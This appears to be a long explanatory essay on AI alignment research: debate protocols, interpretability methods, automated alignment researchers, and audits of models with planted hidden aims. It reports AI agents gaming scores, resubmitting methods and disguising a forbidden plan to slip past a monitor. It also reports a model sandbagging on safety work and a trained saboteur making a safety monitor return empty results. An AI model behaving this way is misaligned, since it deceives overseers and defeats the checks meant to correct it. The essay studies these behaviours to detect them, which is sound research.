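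The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. If one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong but neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being right. If the errors were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37 percent chance of being sound, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong without knowing more about where the mistake is. Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest debater can therefore win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

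The most important assumption is *stability*. An honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A correct argument with 100 essential steps can fail this condition. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99 percent instead of the correct 100, the conclusion again falls to 37 percent, and the prover has to establish a difference of one percentage point. An argument with three independent lines of evidence is much more stable. If each line is enough to establish the conclusion and has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 99.9 percent, and it stays at about 99.9 percent if the estimator lowers each probability to 89 percent.

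Many important truths may have only fragile arguments. Mathematicians often rely on long proofs in which every step is necessary, and a safety case for a new AI system might look similar. Researchers have yet to work out mathematically how far a better protocol could weaken the stability assumption. They will also have to examine actual examples to learn whether the questions that matter for alignment have stable arguments, since that depends partly on the subject matter.

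### Proofs and human trials

Once theorists have specified how the judge behaves, they can prove that an honest strategy wins against every opponent and establish how much computation it needs. Small teams can do this work, and the same three people wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers. The difficult part is inventing a protocol and finding assumptions that are both realistic and strong enough to prove something. After that, other people can check the proof, look for a counterexample or try to weaken an assumption. Some of debate theory can therefore now be divided among researchers, like ARC's work on random networks, although progress may again depend on a new idea if another obstacle appears.

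No proof can show that people are good judges, so researchers have to test this with human participants. The results so far are encouraging but limited. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about a story that the judges couldn't read in full. The judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

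In these experiments, the judges mainly lacked information. They would probably have answered most of the questions correctly if they had read the story, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations. Judges of a superhuman system might instead see all the evidence and still not understand it. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit in an earlier experiment with a shorter format (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). The details of the format evidently matter, and researchers have to test which ones work.

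Such trials need many participants and much organization, but different groups can run them at the same time. Refusing AI assistance would be less of a handicap here than in most experimental work, because the models that argue are objects of study and the judges have to be people anyway. Researchers would mainly lose help with software and transcript analysis.

Errors that most judges share, like those of Google DeepMind's juries, are the hardest to deal with because adding more judges doesn't remove them. A system trained to win debates may also learn to steer judges toward questions that most of them get wrong. To fix this, researchers would need to know which human judgments are unreliable, but for questions beyond human ability they have no known answers to check those judgments against.

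## Interpretability: new concepts and bulk analysis

ARC wants explanations of neural networks that an algorithm can use, even if people can't read them, while most researchers in mechanistic interpretability want explanations that people can understand. These researchers first have to decide what parts to divide a network into, a conceptual problem on which small teams have made progress with tiny models. Then they have to find out what each part does, and a large model can have tens of millions of parts. Language models now do much of this second job, so a ban on AI help would slow it much more than the first.

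### More concepts than neurons

Neurons are the obvious part of a network to study first. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single thing, such as a curve, but most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore can't read a language model just by listing what its neurons respond to.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested a possible reason. In this literature, a *feature* is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. The *superposition hypothesis* is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap slightly, so one active feature makes others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active, because few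 are then active at once.

For example, suppose a network has to pass on two features, *a* and *b*, through a single number *h*. It can set *h* = *a* − *b* and later recover *a* as max(0, *h*) and *b* as max(0, −*h*). If only *a* is active, with a strength of 0.8, then *h* is 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. The method also works if only *b* is active. It fails only when both are active. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give an *h* of 0.3, and the network recovers 0.3 and 0. If each feature is independently active one time in ten, both are active one time in 100. A network that used *h* for *a* alone would lose *b* one time in ten.

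Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see whether training produces such arrangements. One network had to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. As the features became rarer, it represented four of them as two opposite pairs, like *a* and *b* above, and eventually all five, pointing toward the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in five dimensions and 80 features in 20 behaved similarly. A version without rectification never used superposition.

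The five-feature network has only 15 adjustable numbers, so anyone can repeat the experiment on a laptop. Neuroscientists and mathematicians had already studied ideas closely related to superposition. The new step was to find a problem small enough for researchers to see the whole arrangement at once. The experiment showed that training can produce superposition, but it did not show how much of it there is in a large language model.

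### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

If features are patterns across many neurons, researchers can look for them with a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It turns the activity at one point in the model, perhaps a list of 4,000 numbers, into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It then approximates the original activity by adding up one fixed pattern for each nonzero entry. Training penalizes both errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of too many nonzero entries. The set of patterns is called a dictionary, and researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to one feature.

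Researchers could still use sparse autoencoders without AI assistance. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network, but it only fits data by a procedure that people have specified, much as a regression does. Researchers have to interpret the patterns it finds.

The method also works on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million features that Anthropic built in 2024 for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features made sense to people and responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images.

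A dictionary's contents depend partly on its size. A dictionary of a thousand features might have a single feature for cities, while one with a million might have a separate feature for each city. This is called *feature splitting*. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the network's activity well, and it's unclear which one matches how the network works. At the extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every passage in the training data, which would amount to memorizing the data.

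Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured splitting in transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. They compared a dictionary of about 4,000 features with one of about 32,000 and found that 57 percent of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one counterpart in the larger one.

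A dictionary also describes the results of a computation, not the computation itself. Someone might learn that a model represents "Texas" in one layer and "Austin" in a later one without learning how the weights lead from one to the other. These links are hard to read off the weights because, when features share neurons, a weight that usefully connects one pair of features also connects pairs of unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general. Anthropic explained model behavior one prompt at a time mainly to avoid these connections.

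Researchers don't agree that neurons are the wrong parts to build explanations from. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that explanations made of neurons need about as few parts as explanations made of dictionary features. That finding is awkward for researchers who spent several years looking for something better than neurons.

### Taking the weights apart

Since 2025, some researchers have tried to divide up a network's weights instead of its activity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

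A layer's weights form a matrix, or table of numbers, that converts incoming activity into outgoing activity. Researchers want to write this matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming activity and adds one pattern to the outgoing activity. There are infinitely many ways to do this, just as 10 can be written as 7 + 3 or 6 + 4, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them.

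The rule is that the network should need only a few pieces for any one input, and removing the others should leave the output unchanged. The first method to use this rule took a lot of compute because each piece was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the pieces much smaller. Describing a piece of a 3,072-by-768 matrix now takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

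They also changed the test of whether the network needs a piece. A helper network predicts each piece's importance *g* for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then run the original network with the piece at a strength of:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training pushes the importances down while trying to keep the output the same.

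The random strengths rule out decompositions that would wrongly pass a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces together. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so that test would count both as unimportant, even though removing only one changes the output by 5. A worse case is a decomposition with a made-up piece for every passage in the training data, each of which reproduces the right output for its own passage. It would pass a test that switched off all the other pieces, although it contains no information about how the network works. With random strengths, the other pieces are partly on and ruin the output.

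The 2025 method found the correct mechanisms in toy networks where researchers already knew them, but it had problems with language models. Random strengths rarely form the most damaging combination, and a deliberate search could find combinations that made the network's predictions worse than random guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore built such a search into the training in their 2026 method. One optimizer improves the decomposition while another searches for the strengths that harm it most.

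They applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used about 10,000 of them. An average of 205 mattered for each word or word fragment. They then varied the number allowed from half to four times the original. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. The number of pieces may therefore be a property of the network, whereas researchers largely choose the size of a dictionary.

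The decomposition is still far from exact. When the strengths vary randomly within the permitted range, the network predicts text only about as well as it did 27 percent of the way through its training. With only the important pieces switched on, the equivalent point in training is between 8 and 12 percent. A short search for damaging combinations does moderate harm, and a search eight times as long destroys the output. Bushnaq and colleagues also don't know how much resistance to these searches to require, since an unlimited search could exploit random noise that has no practical importance.

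This work took more computing power than the experiments on superposition, but not much by the standards of AI companies. Judging from the sizes of the networks and the length of the training run, one run took roughly 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which one modern AI chip could do in a week or two. The full project needed many such runs, because the method changed repeatedly in response to results. Studying larger models could take much more computing power, since the helper network here already has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

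Eight people wrote the paper, and their list of contributions credits most of the main ideas to one or two of them. Some of these ideas depended on experiments, since the team discovered the weakness of random strengths by trying the earlier method on larger models. The conceptual half of interpretability is insight-bound, but its researchers get evidence about their definitions much sooner than agent foundations researchers do.

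### Naming millions of parts

Once researchers have a dictionary, they have to find out what its features mean. The 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary come from one layer of one model. If a person took five minutes to read examples of a feature and label it, labeling them all would take about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 working years. The work can be divided almost perfectly, so 1,400 people could do it in a year, but they would have to start again for the next model.

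Language models make this practical. In the usual procedure, an ordinary program collects passages in which a feature is active, and a language model reads them and writes a label. To test the label, a second language model is given only the label and some passages, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual activity.

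Bushnaq and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label the 10,000 most active pieces of their model. For each piece, Gemini received up to 30 short passages, along with statistics on the words that the piece responds to and the words that the model predicts next. Gemini then wrote a label of about eight words. At five minutes per piece, a person would have needed about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work.

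The automatic labels contain errors. For example, they missed that two pieces tend to respond to words near the very beginning of a text, whatever the words are. People who look only at the strongest examples make similar mistakes. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the text that activates Anthropic's best-known feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only when the feature is highly active. Someone who relied on a label like "deception" could make the same mistake about a more important feature.

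### Tracing one answer

Labels describe what the parts respond to, but researchers also want to know how the parts work together to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these interactions in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, and used it to graph which features influenced which others for each prompt. They removed the weakest connections and grouped related features by hand, then tested the result by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model.

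In one case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently worked out the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

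Anthropic said that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that scaling up to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning might require AI assistance. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took three hours, successful or not, each insight took about 12 hours on average. Even the successful attempts captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the method did not explain why the model attends to particular earlier words.

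Newer tools have greatly reduced the hours needed. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, do it instead, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a simple graph and 61 cents for a denser one. They tested it on graphs of a two-billion-parameter Google model answering 100 questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate step in 97 cases and missed it in two. In the remaining case, the graph did not contain the step.

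They also compared its groups of features with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67 percent of the time with the human groups and 81 percent with automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, which used passages of text, the scores were almost equal. But language models wrote the descriptions and took the tests in both cases, so the comparison may favor groupings that seem natural to a language model.

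Arora and colleagues compared human-written and automatic labels for eight groups from a graph for the capitals task in an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The two kinds of label predicted what activates each group about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 for the human-written labels and 0.77 for the automatic ones. The automatic labels were better at predicting each group's effect on the model's answer, at 0.81 against 0.65. *Circuit Oracle* (2026) presents a team of AI agents that answers a researcher's questions about a graph, such as whether the model relied on an irrelevant clue.

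It is less clear whether researchers can now explain a larger share of prompts. The 97 percent isn't comparable to the earlier quarter, because researchers already knew how to explain questions about capitals. On arithmetic, the labels from Patel and colleagues were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. They also annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, which would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand. A language model picked out ten for review, and people judged two interesting. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text did not mention water. The model being studied then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

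The standard for a good explanation is also rising. Bushnaq and colleagues studied why their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and found six pieces that seemed to explain it. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others that a pronoun often follows the verb. With only these six pieces, the model gives "her" a probability of 90 percent, compared with 59 percent for the complete model. But when an opponent chooses the strengths of the remaining pieces, the probability falls below 0.05 percent. The six pieces can produce "her" by themselves, but they don't explain how the full model keeps other answers less likely.

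A more faithful explanation of that one word has 150 pieces, and an opponent can still lower the probability to 44 percent. Bushnaq and colleagues followed the main routes by hand but did not try to understand all 150 pieces, which would take more than 12 hours at five minutes each. They suspect that much of the existing research on circuits has the same weakness as the six-piece explanation. If so, the true share of explained prompts in 2025 was lower than a quarter.

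### Working without the labeling models

Without language models, nobody could label and trace a neural network's parts on the present scale. But researchers use language models for this work partly because their labor is cheap, and there are several ways to need less of it.

Researchers could estimate how many of 34 million features have a clear meaning by labeling 1,000 chosen at random. The labeling would take 83 hours and give an estimate accurate to about 3 percentage points. However, a sample would probably miss rare features. If ten of the 34 million concerned deceiving the user, a sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 3,400 chance of including any of them.

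A targeted search would work better than reading examples for all 34 million features. A researcher could write 100 conversations that involve deception and 100 similar ones that don't, then use an ordinary program to list the features that are much more active in the first set. Someone would then have to read examples for perhaps 50 features. This method finds only what people think to look for, and only if the conversations they write resemble real cases.

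Ordinary software can also do some of the sorting. Arora and colleagues group features with a standard clustering algorithm, which compares the words that each feature depends on and the answers it promotes. People have to choose the number of groups, and a language model is first used to write the labels. Researchers without AI assistance could use the same sorting method and write the labels themselves. They could also run the experiments that suppress or activate a group, since these need only code and computing power.

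A third option is to study smaller models, as researchers already do when looking for new concepts. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories, and found its pieces and graphs cleaner than those of the larger model. Outside researchers have had free software for tracing open models since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so they don't need a company's permission or its newest model. But a model that can barely finish a story is unlikely to plan to deceive its developers, so small models may lack the behavior that matters most.

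Decomposing models into better parts would save the most labor. If a decomposition doesn't split features, researchers don't have to label the same mechanism many times. Explanations may also carry over from one prompt to another. Of the 150 pieces in the graph for "The princess lost", 95 also appear at the same place in the graph for "The prince lost", so someone who understood the first would have a good start on the second. A conceptual advance can thus reduce the labor of later researchers, an effect that the simple formula for speedups leaves out.

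### Whether full understanding is realistic

Even with better parts, a full description of a frontier model would be enormous. The small model had roughly one part in use for every 2,800 weights in the matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. At the same rate, a model with a trillion weights would have about 350 million parts. Labeling them by hand would take nearly 15,000 working years, and researchers would still have to learn how the parts interact. Nobody knows whether the number of parts grows in proportion to model size, but a model that stores more facts presumably needs more of them.

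Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless defend complete reverse engineering as a long-term aim. Because the pieces they divide a network into have to work in any combination, explanations of single inputs should add up to explanations of whole behaviors and eventually the whole model. They think people need to understand networks at the level of weights before they can design minds with the qualities they want. They expect to automate most of the analysis, so their plan assumes the kind of help that unaided researchers would not have.

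In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from the ambitious goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They now start with a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on a task that stands in for the real goal. Earlier that year, the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, a much simpler tool.

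A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity that separates two kinds of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. Making one takes labeled examples and very little computing. If a person can label an example in a minute, 1,000 examples take about 17 hours. Auditors who search models for hidden aims also rely on narrow tools like this. Researchers without AI assistance can therefore take the pragmatic approach, even though they can't feasibly label a full dictionary.

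Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still worth pursuing and that researchers were finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Anthropic is also still working on dictionaries, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new type of sparse autoencoder that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

The pragmatists have the better evidence so far, because probes are already useful and nobody has fully explained even a small language model. But a probe only detects what its designer had examples of. A developer who worries that a model has an aim nobody has thought of can't collect examples of it, and needs a way to survey everything the model has learned. At present, that requires a better way to divide the model into parts and a great deal of labor to analyze them. Without AI help, people could make much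 more progress on finding a better way to divide the model than on analyzing all the parts.

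## Training fixes, evaluations and audits

Developers can often change a model's behavior without knowing how the model produces it. If a chatbot agrees with whatever its users believe, developers can train it on better answers and check whether it still does this. This work takes many experiments and usually produces a score, so people can directly compare human researchers with AI agents. The agents did better in the two main comparisons of 2026, on problems where people had already decided what to measure.

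### From a failure to a fix

Researchers choose a failure, build a measure of it, propose a fix, train a model and test the result. Then they revise the fix, or sometimes the measure, and repeat the cycle.

Suppose a model deceives users by saying things it knows to be false when they pressure it. Researchers can first find out what the model believes by asking neutral questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. They then repeat each question with some pressure added, such as the offer of a tip for a welcome answer or a document that names Sydney instead of Canberra, and count how often the model contradicts its earlier answer. One possible fix is to train the model to give its original answer despite the pressure. Researchers then have to try new kinds of pressure, in case the model has only learned to resist the ones in its training. They also have to test its other abilities,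 because a model that contradicts every user might do well on this measure and be useless.

Choosing the failure and designing the measure take judgment, while the rest is mostly coding, computing and reading. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) writes that designing the measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and groups that task with conceptual work when considering what AI could take over. In a short post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) also leaves it to people to work out which dangers to prepare for and to interpret surprises.

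### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, a model is given two chatbot replies and predicts which one people would prefer. The student learns from examples that the teacher has labeled, some of them incorrectly. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would repeat its mistakes, but one that can already judge replies to some extent may do better.

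Wen and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that scores 64.6 percent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97.

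In the experiment, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. After five more days, the best result from nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Many of the agents' methods were simple. One reached 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them. A human researcher could have devised this method. But Wen and colleagues report that the agents also succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail, so the researchers' intuition was an unreliable guide. When intuition is unreliable and a training run takes less than two hours, trying many ideas is a good strategy, and the agents could try far more than two people could.

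People still helped the agents by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result instead of four times. A detailed workflow written by people made them do worse.

The comparison was uneven in other ways. The people tuned known methods, while the agents started with the code for those methods and could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the model that happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. On a coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program. Wen and colleagues had predicted none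 of these tricks. They disqualified the ones they found, but repeated scoring on the same test questions probably still makes 0.97 somewhat too high.

They therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

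A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The method improved the model's score by half a point, which is within the range of chance. It relies on the strong model's initial preferences between pairs of replies, which were too weak on Anthropic's production data to correct the teacher's mistakes. It is unclear whether this was the agents' best method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a general audience, calls it their most effective, whereas Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the method that reached 0.97 has not had a production trial. The researchers tried only one method and one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so the failure doesn't show that the agents' ideas can't transfer.

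### Ten failures and 28 researchers

A broader comparison followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten failures that researchers could already measure with public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The failures included deception, flattery, social bias, invented claims and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

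For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed.

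Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores to methods with uneven results. A method that closes 80, 40 and 10 percent of the distance on three benchmarks scores about 32 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 43. If it fails to improve one of the three, it scores zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

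The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human idea. On three of the seven, they had little to beat because no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. On the other four, they needed 8.6 hours.

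However, the people could not test and revise their ideas. Most training methods fail at first for some dull reason, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and someone who only writes a proposal can't find this out. If the agents tried about 150 methods at an even pace over 48 hours, they had tried 20 by the time they passed the human mark, and could learn from each score. The people had submitted about four ideas per failure and had seen no scores. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

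Taking the best of 150 methods also inflates the agents' final score. If all 150 were equally good and chance moved each score by about 2 points, the best would appear about 5 points better than it was, while the best of four would appear only 2 points better. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, a result that doesn't depend on this kind of luck. This confirms that the methods work, but it doesn't show how far ahead of the human ideas they are.

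The ability checks were also loose enough to miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Models got worse at following detailed instructions under all ten reported methods.

The human researchers could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals, as long as the central idea was their own. The study therefore provides evidence about how good people's first ideas are, but little evidence about how fast people could carry out the whole cycle without AI.

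Those first ideas often resembled the agents' ideas. For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything. Chen and colleagues also started 30 agent runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well.

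The agents still drew on human research. Before they began, four other agents surveyed the published literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single run on flattery, the result fell from 29 to 21 percent. Ninety-eight percent of the methods that agents proposed for flattery built on an approach people had published in 2023. The agents were very good at developing ideas that human researchers had already supplied, and in a field with no such literature they might have fewer ideas to build on.

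An early trial provides some evidence that this approach works on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the best version, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent on an automated test of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was working directly toward that test, while the released model's training had wider aims.

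### What an hour costs

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while model use cost about $4 an hour per agent. An eight-hour human idea therefore cost up to $1,200. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five, the agents outperformed the best human idea after 32 agent-hours, or about $130. These figures exclude computing power for training, which both humans and agents need. The $22 per hour in the April experiment included that computing power.

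People also have to check what the agents did. AI monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a given failure came from these runs.

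The 2.4 percent covers only what the monitors noticed. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models find cheating in records of research agents' work. The typical record was more than a million characters long and contained 264 commands, one of which was a cheat. A person would need about 12 hours to read one. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms.

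Another risk is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does poor work. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model sandbagged on safety research tasks. Researchers who don't use AI assistants avoid this risk and most of the monitoring it requires, so the difference between $150 and $4 overstates what they lose.

### Choosing what to measure

The gains in the August study also depended heavily on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. The team's best method closed 71 percent of the distance on that benchmark. On two others for the same failure, it closed 2 percent and −12 percent, so the model got worse on one of them. In a larger trial on disguised harmful requests, three teams each improved scores on the benchmark they were working on, but on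 average the gains did not carry over to the others.

People had prevented this in the main experiment by choosing several benchmarks with different sources and formats. They also read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark to check that the answer key was right, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that a bad response showed the failure rather than a misunderstanding of the question.

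Agents are not yet good at designing benchmarks. Li and colleagues at Meta had an agent build benchmarks for AI research agents, revising each one over ten rounds. The benchmark it built alone was too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. When a person gave the agent one sentence about what to measure, Opus 5 scored 83 on the resulting benchmark. When the agent was given detailed instructions and a selection of sources, the score fell to 66.

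A benchmark can produce low scores because its questions are impossible, so Li and colleagues had AI judges reject faulty versions. The judges caught some that leaked their own answers. The test without human direction was run only once, but human advice helped again when another run stalled. After a person suggested longer tasks, complete code instead of excerpts, and grading based on what the repaired program does, the agent's score on its own benchmark fell to 64, compared with 88 when it continued without advice.

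*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' experiment plans with those in human papers and supports the same conclusion. Agents recovered the general problem better than the specific choices of what to compare and how to evaluate. Their average agreement with people was 0.36 in designing experiments and 0.65 in writing up findings. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark experiment, because an agent's choice can differ from a person's without being worse.

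### Searching for a hidden aim

A benchmark is useful only if researchers already know what failure to look for. In an alignment audit, investigators examine a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. To test whether audits work, one group can train a model to have a particular fault and ask another group to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had human research teams audit a model with a planted aim that it had learned not to reveal. A team can audit such a model only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Teams also differ in skill, and there are few experts to recruit, so the exercise could not produce a reliable success rate for human auditors.

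Agents can start from scratch as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published that July, a single agent playing the same game found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to stick with their first hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. The most useful tools were interpretability methods and a search engine for the model's training data. Anthropic had used the game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate how well it works.

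*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger collection of test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. An agent based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. When the agent could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The rate rose to 58 percent with the best tool, which has a second AI write many openings for the model to continue. These continuations sometimes contain information that the model would not give as an assistant.

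Some tools uncovered good evidence but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, mistook noise for a signal or failed to draw the right conclusion. They might be more useful to people. Anthropic notes that its agents sometimes struggled where a human wouldn't, such as in keeping track of a long investigation, so the agents' results may not show which tools would help human auditors.

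Audits can also have a low success rate because the models don't reliably show their planted behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models clearly showed their planted behavior, meaning in more than half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it. These models were smaller than the ones Sheshadri and colleagues audited. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that their larger models showed the behaviors more often than the original model did, so the problem probably affects their results less.

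The best evidence on people and agents working together comes from a blind test at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and summaries. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

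The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but the conversations did not stand out in the averages or the overall summary because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman identified these two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In one, a saboteur asked to repair a safety monitor made it return empty results instead. The test shows only that this kind of audit can catch an obvious case, since the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did and a careful one might leave no evidence in its conversations.

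### The cycle by hand

Without AI assistance, researchers could still choose which failures to target, design and inspect benchmarks, and judge whether a better score means the model has improved. They did most of this themselves in the 2026 studies. They could also still use many of the training methods. Three-quarters of the agents' methods in the August study used text written by the model being trained, which is the object of study in that role, not an assistant.

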